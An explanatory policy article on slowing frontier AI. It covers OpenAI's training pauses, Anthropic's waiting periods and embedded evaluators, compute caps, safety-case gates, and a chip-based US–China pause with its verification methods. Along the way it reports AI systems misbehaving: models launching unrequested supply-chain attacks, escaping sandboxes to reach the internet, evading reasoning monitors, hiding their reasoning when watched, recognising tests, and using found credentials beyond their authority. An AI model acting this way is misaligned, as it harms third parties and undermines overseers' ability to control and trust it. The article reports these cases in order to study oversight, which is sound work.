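The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, got a different result. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the Institute placed a pre-release version of Astra in a full simulation with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a software supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through a component they get from someone else. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets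 were outside the task. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs.

The gap between the models may partly reflect skill, since the Institute counted completed attacks and a more capable model will complete more of the attacks it starts. Skill cannot explain why Astra attempted no attacks in OpenAI's test but completed them in more than a quarter of the Institute's runs. OpenAI modelled its test on the July incident, which had also shaped its new safeguards, so Astra's good behaviour in that test may not carry over to an unfamiliar situation. The two tests may also have used different versions of Astra.

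Because the filters were off, neither result measures the risk from an ordinary customer's account. Both are more relevant to research inside the company, where the July agents had also worked without filters. Monitoring has limits there too. In Astra's system card, which describes the model's testing and safeguards, OpenAI reports that models of this class could evade the monitors that read their written reasoning. OpenAI found this mostly when it instructed the models to try.

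The Institute's finding became public on 28 September, 25 days after the rollout began.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

By then OpenAI had paused training again, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. In August the company had said it was introducing controls so that no single compromised system would be enough to give a model such access. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quoted its promise to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. As stated, this was broader than the August pause, which had covered only some reinforcement learning.

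The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models on 1 October, which implies that the pause began on 20 September. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environment. They escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired before it restarted. OpenAI said it had found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors, which is a much weaker claim than saying that no route exists.

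OpenAI now trains its frontier models offline, using stored copies of web pages instead of live ones. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the restriction will last until better safeguards justify wider access, and that OpenAI did not explain what would count as better.

The tests also revealed a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much web software uses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem. They did not release updated versions until OpenAI told them about the flaw, so most users had no way to get the fix for months.

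GPT-6.1 Astra was due for public release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of the company holding back a model that needs more time to meet its standards. OpenAI now uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use or from internal use to customers.

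### Can a company stop itself?

OpenAI's pauses showed that a short voluntary pause is possible despite competition. The company reported great expense and delays to frontier research, and it gave up a planned product launch. Mia Glaese, who leads research there, told reporters that the company was committed to higher standards even when they affected the pace of internal development, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*.

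But the pauses were short. A company with a lead of even a month or two can pause for two weeks and still be ahead. OpenAI has not yet shown that it would stay paused for six months while a rival overtook it.

The criticism that OpenAI paused only after its agents had done harm is partly wrong. OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of test results, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer had used it. The September pause followed an escape that OpenAI says it contained. But all of these steps came after the Hugging Face attack. When OpenAI received similar warnings in May and June, it let the work continue, and in July it stopped for two days. The attack probably changed what OpenAI was willing to stop for, though Astra's growing ability might have led it to tighten its rules anyway.

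The other half of the criticism, that OpenAI alone decided when to restart, is much harder to answer. A committee of its own safety leaders advises management, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. No outsider could prolong a pause. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company, took no payment and had access to more than a thousand complete transcripts, but their review did not cover OpenAI's planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, although they say the text notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. In October METR and Redwood described further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had repaired those affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that they had not verified this.

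The public learned of the two-week pause after it had ended, and of the October restart 22 days after it happened. In August, OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the standard it judged itself against, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). There may be good reasons for every change it made, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether OpenAI restarted because the work was safe or because the delay had become too expensive. Amodei responded to the incident by proposing evaluators who work inside the companies.

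The pauses gave people who run essential services little time to prepare. Astra's rollout began 27 days after the first warning about it, less than a third of the 90 days Project Zero allows for fixing a single flaw. Most of the hardening took place on OpenAI's own research computers. Elsewhere, defenders' head start depends on how long Astra's refusals withstand attempts to bypass them, and on how soon another developer offers the same abilities with weaker refusals.

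## Anthropic's pacing plan: waiting periods, evaluators and a six-week delay

OpenAI alone decided when to end its pauses, but Dario Amodei wants outsiders to be able to check such decisions. In two essays, from September and November 2026, he argued that AI companies should slow the growth of their models' capabilities, and that evaluators and governments should hold them to it. By the second essay, Anthropic had adopted parts of this plan, mostly in a weaker form than he wants Congress to require.

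### Three steps and five principles

Amodei wrote in September that he had been convinced by AI's far faster progress since about the summer, which came mainly from models helping to build their successors, and by the attack on Hugging Face, which had shown how a swarm of agents could behave. He warned against dismissing the attack as one company's failure, since milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. A month earlier, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of its models going out of control from "very low" to "low", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

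His plan had three steps. First, every frontier company would host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

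In November Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. The table lists each one alongside what Anthropic had done by then.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic had done by 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment each time a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and public disclosure of serious incidents | Assessments before more powerful training runs, signed off by its Responsible Scaling Officer |
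| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or outsiders they license, and power for the government to block a model | Voluntary assessment by METR |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access at every frontier company | Access for METR, SecureBio and Accenture |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend | A wait of 14 days, as an experiment |
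| Pacing | A block on training or deployment when a model's capabilities pass a threshold and its safeguards have not kept up | Pretraining moved from November to January at the earliest, some general releases held back, internal use of one model limited |

The government's power to block would cover training and internal use as well as commercial releases. Amodei wants the government to follow a defined administrative procedure, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still supports the power, because he trusts the companies' own judgement even less.

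Amodei still rejects a full pause. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build AI safely; he says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Only the argument about authoritarian states depends on what rivals do, so thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that everyone joined. thezvi also finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build such systems safely, or how the company would find out that it couldn't. Lifland instead wants an early pause, partly to show China that the United States is serious, with development resuming slowly only if negotiations failed.

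### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic says it will extend its six-week pretraining delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident prompted the decision. As Tech Trenches points out, Anthropic had already said in its share prospectus of 26 October that it had postponed pretraining for more than a month to protect the new model's weights from theft. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without any of Anthropic's filters, so there is a good case for securing the computers before the model exists.

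Meanwhile, Anthropic moved dozens of staff from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to security, alignment and monitoring, and is moving well over 100 more, according to Business Today's *Why Anthropic is slowing down its next AI model*. It also set up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights, replaced some outside software with its own, and reviewed its training data. Staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in internal systems, though that number is hard to interpret without knowing how many were serious.

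These measures harden only Anthropic's own computers. Other people benefit if the measures prevent theft and keep AI agents contained, and Anthropic has had trouble with both. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article with a useful collection of reactions to the essay, reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs in late July, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The prospectus disclosed that four Anthropic models had got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, the model used a password it had discovered to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials and changed settings.

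The hold on general releases is separate from the six-week pretraining delay. Anthropic found that its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests, were not good enough for more capable models, and it will hold some launches until the classifiers improve. It also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) conflates these measures and describes the six weeks as a delay in releasing a model. The distinction matters to anyone running a hospital or a water utility because a release hold keeps a finished, more capable model away from attackers now, while the pretraining delay concerns a model that does not exist yet.

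### How a waiting period slows research

Under Amodei's proposed speed limit, a company that trains a significantly more capable frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later frontier models. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but does not object to AI models doing routine jobs at AI companies, such as writing code that filters data, as they have for years.

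Suppose a company has just finished model B, which speeds up its research more than the older model A did. Its researchers would switch to B the same day, but a rule requires them to keep using A for a waiting period. Their work continues at the old speed during that period, so the company loses less time than the period lasts.

Let *s*<sub>A</sub> and *s*<sub>B</sub> be the speed of research with each model, and *w* the length of the wait. During the wait the company does *w* × *s*<sub>A</sub> of work. With model B it would have done the same work in *w* × *s*<sub>A</sub>/*s*<sub>B</sub> days. The next model is therefore late by

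*w* × (1 − *s*<sub>A</sub>/*s*<sub>B</sub>).

If B makes research 25% faster than A did, a 75-day wait delays the next model by 15 days. That model has its own wait, which delays the one after it, and the delays add up.

| Gain in research speed from each new model | Delay from one 75-day wait | Total after five 75-day waits | Total after five 14-day waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 days | 34 days | 6 days |
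| 25% | 15 days | 75 days | 14 days |
| 50% | 25 days | 125 days | 23 days |
| 100% | 38 days | 188 days | 35 days |

The total delay can therefore be shorter or longer than a single wait, depending on how many models the company trains and how much each one helps. If new models gave researchers no help, the rule would not delay them. The rule slows research most when AI is accelerating it most, which is what Amodei wants from a control rod. The calculation assumes that each model takes longer to develop than the wait lasts. If a company could finish the next model during the wait, it would have to develop it entirely with the old one.

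The wait also gives people time to study a new model before it helps design another. Anthropic's safety researchers may use the model as soon as the company approves it for internal use, so for 14 days they have a better tool than the company's capabilities researchers.

Waiting periods pose practical difficulties. A commenter on the blog of the AI Futures Project, Lifland's forecasting group, considered a nine-month wait and thought it would be hard to say when training ends. The commenter also feared that capabilities would build up during the wait without feedback from real use on how well the models were aligned. A company might also improve its models in many small steps, none "significantly" more capable than the last, and so never trigger the waiting period.

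### What the delays might amount to

The AI Futures Project has added such waits to its own model of AI progress, which is much more elaborate than the calculation above. Lifland reports results for two milestones, first an AI system that matches the best human researchers at AI research and so fully automates it, and later a system that can automate nearly all white-collar work. A wait of 60 to 90 days delays the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. If Anthropic kept to its 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI takes over its own development, the first would be delayed by about two weeks and the second by about four.

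The later milestone moves further because, as the table shows, there have been more waits by then and each new model contributes more to research.

For the longer wait, Lifland assumes that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. He rightly calls these assumptions generous. Amodei published his proposal on 30 November 2026 and, according to Tech Trenches, named no bill, sponsor or committee for the speed limit. Another reader of the AI Futures Project's blog estimated that the United States would need four to six years to get from a first draft to an enforceable rule. A third replied that Congress had passed emergency laws within days after the attacks of September 2001 and during the pandemic. Amodei's wording also covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so it might not apply to the small improvements that Lifland includes.

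In the same model, the six-week pretraining delay, which got the headlines, put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay, and the large run can use their results when it starts. A 14-day wait would have several times the effect if the company kept it up for years.

All these figures are medians of wide distributions, so a median delay of two months is compatible with many simulated futures in which the wait hardly matters. The medians also depend on the model's assumption that AI will take over AI research. Chris Selland, a lecturer in entrepreneurship quoted in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, considers the alarm about recursive self-improvement largely hyperbole, and if he is right, a waiting period would have little to delay.

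The median delay also doesn't measure how much safer the world would be. Researchers might discover a dangerous behavior in a new model during those two months, or they might find nothing. If only one company waits, a rival could reach both milestones first, and the wait would have changed little except which company got there first.

### Waiting periods, compute caps and safety cases

Governments could also slow frontier AI by capping the computing power that companies devote to AI research. Or they could set up gates that a model may pass only after its developer has made a safety case of the kind OpenAI now uses in its own reviews.

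| | Waiting period | Cap on research computing | Safety-case gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Use of the newest model in research | Computation spent on research | Training or deployment above a capability threshold |
| When the restriction ends | After a fixed time | When the government raises the cap | When the developer shows that its safeguards are adequate |
| What officials must decide | Whether a model is significantly more capable, and which research improves capabilities | Which computing counts as research | Whether the evidence is good enough |
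| Ways around it | Small steps, research under a safety label | Research disguised as customer service, more efficient methods | Selective evidence, tests that the model recognises |

If the government caps the computation companies use for research, they can still use their remaining chips to serve customers. The scheme in *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary* combines a hard limit on total computation for research and development with a tax that rises as a company approaches the limit. A separate limit on single training runs makes evasion harder. In AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the government would measure models' capabilities and adjust its rules for allocating computing power based on the results. It could also set a ceiling on the capabilities of models that companies use to automate research. This resembles a waiting period, except that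 the ceiling rises when the government chooses rather than after a set number of days.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a simple estimate of how much a cap would slow progress. It measures progress by the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task would take a person. If the growth rate of computing power halves, the growth rate of this task length halves too. Suppose the length doubles every four months. After a year, models can handle tasks eight times as long. With half the growth in computing power, the length doubles every eight months and is only about 2.8 times as long after a year.

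The result assumes that researchers need more computing power for experiments to keep finding better methods. This assumption excludes the case that worries people most, a runaway in which AI improves its own software without more chips. The formula is therefore least reliable for one of the outcomes a cap is supposed to prevent.

A one-off cut would also wear off. In the model behind *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, the capability of the best AI system is a stock, *E*, measured in units of training computation. It grows by *P* × *S* a year, where *P* is the performance of the training computers and *S* the efficiency of the software. The rate of progress is this growth divided by the stock:

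(*P* × *S*)/*E*.

If *P* suddenly falls to a tenth of its previous level, the rate of progress does too. *E* then grows slowly, so if companies can keep adding chips and improving software from the lower level, *P* × *S* grows faster than *E* and progress speeds up again. A fixed cap prevents growth in chips but not in software efficiency.

Amodei is open to caps but more enthusiastic about gates, because they give companies a reason to make their technology safer. Better safeguards let a company proceed sooner under a gate, whereas a cap makes it wait just as long however good its safety research is. He suggests that Congress could give the decision to the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

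Lifland prefers caps to gates, which require evidence of safety that is hard to get. If experts think there is an 80% chance that a model is not secretly pursuing its own aims, the odds are four to one. To reach 99%, or 99 to one, they would need evidence about 25 times as likely to appear if the model is safe as if it is not. Good behaviour in a test is much weaker evidence than that, because a deceptive model that recognised the test would behave well too. *ai companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety* includes a similar calculation. Even under some very optimistic assumptions, a developer would need evidence with a ratio of 13 to one to bring the existential risk down to 0.25%.

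Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that testers found GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it. Rodriguez adds that since 2025 OpenAI's rules have allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

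A government gate would at least remove that escape. But with the evidence now available, officials who required a convincing safety case might approve nothing, and the gate would amount to the pause that Amodei rejects. If they accepted what companies can show today, the gate would slow development very little. OpenAI's statement of 30 November that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it has the same gap. Tech Trenches notes that the statement has no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body. Waits and caps can begin before anyone knows how to prove that a model is safe, so they suit the next year or two better. A gate could replace them as the tests improve.

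### What evaluators can see

These rules would mean little if outsiders had to judge compliance without seeing inside the data centres. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* compares the speed limit with Cold War nuclear treaties, which capped missiles that satellites could count. A data centre where an AI model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where a model is answering users' questions. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators to address this problem.

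Anthropic promised the evaluators desks in its offices, access badges and company laptops, according to Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*. Amodei also wants them to be free to publish their main conclusions about risks, incidents and the access they received, without editing by the company, according to a summary in 24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект*.

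METR's review of Anthropic is the best example so far. METR worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings a week later. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the company's own use of AI. Nobody outside could have worked this out from public tests. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so readers have to trust METR's reading of documents they cannot see.

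thezvi concludes that the companies have not delivered the full access they promised. He thinks this can happen even to well-meaning companies, which have trade secrets to protect and find the whole exercise expensive and annoying. Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog raised a worse problem. A company that gives access voluntarily can withdraw it, and would be most tempted to do so just when an evaluator's findings threatened to stop a training run. Bank examiners, whom Amodei takes as his model, have a legal right to enter. His proposed law would give AI evaluators one too, but the present arrangement depends on the companies' goodwill.

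Even good access is of little use if nobody is assigned to check whether a rule is followed. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic has not said whether anyone verifies the 14-day wait or logs which jobs used the new model. Publishing a log would be an easy improvement, and an evaluator could compare it with the company's internal records.

### Regulatory capture, antitrust and motives

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Gabriela Ramos, a former senior official at UNESCO, welcomes Amodei's call for more time but fears that his September plan could be a way to forestall real regulation. She asks who would select the evaluators, and why a body run by the industry should make decisions that affect all of humanity. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, says that large companies with many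 lawyers would write the rules and shut out newcomers, and that Amodei has no plan for restraining the regulators themselves.

The November principles address part of this. Government agencies, or outsiders they license, would do the testing. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a small firm that builds products on existing models would be exempt. A young company trying to reach the frontier would have to comply, and Tech Trenches points out that it would pay for the same tests and waits with a fraction of Anthropic's money. On the other hand, a wait hurts the leader most if companies further behind may use their weaker models at once, so Anthropic would gain from such a rule only if it were behind.

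Critics have a stronger case against Anthropic's record on state law. In June the company said that Congress should override state rules only with a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposals. In October, according to Tech Trenches, a leaked draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress would have overridden state rules on disclosing risks, outside evaluation and reporting incidents. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and it would have had to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Two days after the full text appeared, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would change the wording on state law. By the end of November Amodei wanted federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed, and did not want compliance to protect companies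 from lawsuits. That is a large shift in six weeks, and the text of an actual bill would be a better guide to Anthropic's position than either essay.

Antitrust law is an obstacle to the second of the September steps. Competitors who agree to limit the rate of progress may be restricting supply as a cartel does, and Mark Zuckerberg told the laboratories to police themselves without forming a cartel. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and wants the government to grant exemptions. Ramos would prefer that the government call for a slowdown, which she thinks would also reduce suspicion of the companies' motives. A statute that imposed the same waiting period on every company would make an agreement between them unnecessary. Anthropic doesn't need an exemption for its own delays, because a company may slow down alone.

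Many critics think the companies stand to make money from a slowdown. Maya Mikhailov, who runs the software company Savvi AI, told PYMNTS that most business customers do not use the most advanced models. A developer that spent less on training and sold more of what it already had could improve its profits before a stock-market listing, while new regulation might hurt its cheaper open-weight and Chinese rivals. Anthropic went public on 19 November, and Amodei's essay followed 11 days later. The shares closed almost 16% higher that day, according to WPXI, but index funds had to buy them at the same time, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

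Amodei maintains that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or much of its lead, for safety. Even Tech Trenches believes that the company did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A delay can be useful even if it is profitable, but the commercial motive is a reason to distrust the company's own account of when it is ready to resume, and therefore an argument for compulsory evaluators.

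David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, argues that if Amodei truly believes frontier AI could end humanity, he should not be running Anthropic. Amodei answers this kind of objection by arguing that other companies will build AI in any case, and that a careful company can pull them towards better practices, which he calls a race to the top. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then take much more interest in those practices. thezvi likes the tactic but points out that Anthropic also speeds up the AI race by competing at the front of it, a tension that Amodei admits.

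A law that bound only American companies would also leave Chinese ones free to continue. Amodei estimates the American lead at six to twelve months. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would cause a delay of up to five months, which would use up most of a six-month lead or less than half of a twelve-month one. Amodei hopes to protect the lead by keeping advanced chips out of China while the two governments negotiate. Lifland thinks even a twelve-month lead is too short for the slowdown he has in mind, and that the United States will probably need China to agree to slow down too.

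## A worldwide pause enforced through chips and treaties

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on how the United States and China could pause frontier AI development together. They propose a "hardwired pause", which would halt the training of new frontier models for about ten years by changing the kind of chips the world's factories make. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the plan in an interview with Nautilus and argued for it in Mint with the economist Barry Eichengreen.

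### Chips that can run a model but not train one

To train a model, a computer repeatedly runs it on an example, measures the error, calculates how each weight should change to reduce it, and updates the weights. Answering users' questions, called inference, only requires running the model. An inference-only chip restricts the operations that training needs, so even a large number of them would be impractical for building the next model. Holliday adds that manufacturers could make the chips run only approved models that had passed safety standards.

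One way to enforce a pause through chips is to fix a single model's weights permanently in each chip. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes an existing example, the HC1 from the Toronto start-up Taalas, which has Meta's small open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B built into its silicon. Taalas claims that the chip produces text 74 times as fast as Nvidia's H200, though nobody had independently tested this when the article appeared. Frontier models are far larger, so each would presumably need many such chips. The HC1 also has some rewritable memory for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust a model's behaviour, so an agreement would have to specify how much adjustment it allowed.

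Chips of this kind sell poorly today because a better model soon makes them obsolete. A ten-year pause would remove that problem.

Under the plan, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models. Governments would register existing chips of this kind, and inspectors would check that owners were not using them for training. Owners would retire them as inference-only chips became available. A few internationally governed research sites could keep training-capable chips for declared work that outsiders could examine.

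Retiring the old chips also deals with the compute overhang, because when the pause ended companies would have few chips to train on and would have to wait for factories to make more. But it would be expensive. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday also warn that the developers of the approved models could become monopolists unless governments regulated them.

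Attackers would keep the models they already have. As the number of inference chips grew, companies could also run more copies of those models and let them work longer on each problem. But unlike a delay of a few months, ten years is long enough for a water utility to replace its pump controllers. Models fixed in silicon would be hard to patch, like the utility's old controllers. If someone found a new way around a model's refusals, the developer could add filters but could not retrain the weights.

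### The few companies that make AI chips possible

The plan depends on how few companies can make the equipment needed for advanced chips. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on these chips. Shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML depends on a single German company, Zeiss, for its mirrors. High-purity quartz comes from a few places, and only a few countries supply refined rare earths.

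*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, adds that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, while three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could therefore count chips as they left a few factories instead of searching for them afterwards. In the worst case, governments could halt production. According to the survey, a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because of its size and complexity.

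But these companies provide control only if their governments cooperate. China has probably come closest to building the whole supply chain at home, because Western restrictions shut it out of parts of the existing one. According to Fithian, it can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign components. He thinks other countries could greatly slow a superpower that openly refused to pause, but that imposing a pause on it would be much harder than getting it to agree. China also has some leverage, because it refines most of the world's rare earths.

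### How inspectors would catch a cheat

Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. Anyone secretly training a significantly better model during a pause would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to disguise the work as something else, such as serving customers. Companies also leave records when they buy chips and deduct the cost from their taxes. Fithian says all of China has less hardware than OpenAI, which would make cheating on this scale especially hard there.

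A large data centre is hard to hide because of its size and electricity use, but the work its chips are doing is easier to hide. Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro wrote in June that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026). So inspectors would need to find the chips and check what they were doing.

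Chips training a large model together must exchange a great deal of data, whereas chips running separate copies of a finished model need little contact with each other. *Article VII* of the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It would therefore let an international agency limit the speed of the connections between chips. If the agency still could not verify how chips were being used, their owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off.

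Chips could also be built to work only with a licence. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which the chip generates a random number and a licensing authority signs it with a secret key. The chip then checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits. A copied licence would not work later, because the chip would have generated a new number. A million chips, each with a thousand separately licensed blocks that need two licences a day for five years, would use several trillion licences. Even then, the chance that a new number matched an old one would be below one in 10<sup>25</sup>. Tampering with the chip or stealing the secret key would be more likely to succeed.

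AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests sending American and Chinese inspectors into frontier AI companies. They could read internal messages, code and records of computer use, but not change anything. This would let them check compliance with rules that counting chips cannot verify, such as a ban on AI research without human involvement. It would also expose each side's trade secrets to its main rival. Anthropic redacted evidence even from the review by METR, an American nonprofit it had invited in. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls for methods that are confidential as well as trusted. Fithian acknowledges that developers are still working on the verification tools and that reliable versions will probably take some time.

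### Why the pause would weaken with time

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computation. If a run needs *N* chips today and training efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, the same run needs *N*/*g*<sup>*t*</sup> chips after *t* years. The table starts with a frontier run that needs 200,000 chips and holds run length and chip quality constant. In the last column, efficiency grows at half the rate of the first case, or about 1.7-fold a year.

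| Years into the pause | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows sixfold each year | Half the rate of tripling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200,000 chips | 200,000 chips | 200,000 chips |
| 1 | 67,000 | 33,000 | 115,000 |
| 3 | 7,400 | 930 | 38,000 |
| 5 | 820 | 26 | 13,000 |
| 10 | 3 | less than 1 | 820 |

If each chip and its cooling use 1.5 kilowatts, 200,000 chips need about 300 megawatts, roughly the output of a medium-sized power station. The 820 chips need 1.2 megawatts. The 26 chips need about 40 kilowatts and would fit in an ordinary server room.

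Researchers dispute how fast efficiency improves, and the last row is not a forecast. If the trend held steady for ten years, someone could train a frontier model on three chips, or on a fraction of one, so it probably won't hold that long. The pause might also slow the gains, since researchers often need large training experiments to test new methods. Approved models running on inference-only chips could help invent new methods, but testing them would still require other chips.

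The cheater in this example would also only reproduce a model from before the pause, which others can already use legally, although a secret copy would have no safeguards or monitoring. After five years of threefold annual gains, a training run with ten times the original computation would still need about 8,200 chips.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that a pause can also weaken if countries keep adding computing power while they comply, because a secret project can then reach the frozen frontier sooner. It finds that an agreement between equally capable countries holds only if the lead a cheater needs for a decisive advantage is long enough. The hardwired pause would largely prevent growth in usable hardware, because the new chips could not train frontier models, but it would not prevent improvements in software. Fithian and his co-authors accept this, and say that whether the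 pause can last a decade depends partly on how fast training efficiency grows.

Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller groups of chips over time. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that cheaters can more easily acquire chips outside the agreement when they need fewer, but finds no size at which the approach breaks down. This is somewhat reassuring about chip tracking but less so about privacy or cost, because lowering a rule's threshold from 100,000 chips to 26 would extend it from a few large companies to universities and ordinary businesses.

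According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, Jakub Pachocki proposed in November that companies agree not to cross common thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Unlike a limit on chips, such a threshold would not become obsolete as training became more efficient. But inspectors need access to a model to measure its perplexity, so the threshold would help limit declared projects but not hidden ones.

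### Two other proposals for an international halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty for a halt that would last until people could safely develop superintelligence, meaning AI capable enough to permanently take power away from humanity. The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, gives a more detailed timetable in *AI 2040: Plan A*. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the group does not oppose economic growth from AI, but thinks people must avoid the risks to enjoy it.

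| | Hardwired pause | Superintelligence treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Production of training-capable chips, and frontier training | Training above a set amount of computation, and dangerous AI research | Frontier development, once AI reaches the level of top human experts |
| How long | About ten years | Until superintelligence would be safe to develop | Five years, from 2035 to 2040 |
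| Who must agree | The United States and China, ideally others | A coalition led by the United States and China | The United States and China, in 2029 |
| Existing chips | Registration and checks, then retirement | Tracking, and checks on their use | Declarations, counts and audits of data centres |
| What continues | Use of approved models, research at supervised sites | Use of current, safe AI | Training in audited data centres, transparent research |

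The treaty restricts research directly, which makes it better suited to dealing with efficiency gains but also more intrusive. Inspectors can count chips, but they would need to know what scientists were working on to enforce a ban on research. *The Closing Window* (2026) outlines a similar system and would restrict research into spreading a training run over many distant computers, because such methods could help people avoid the monitored data centres. The system would let people run existing models, but if a catastrophically dangerous model appeared, monitoring would have to extend to any small group of chips able to run it.

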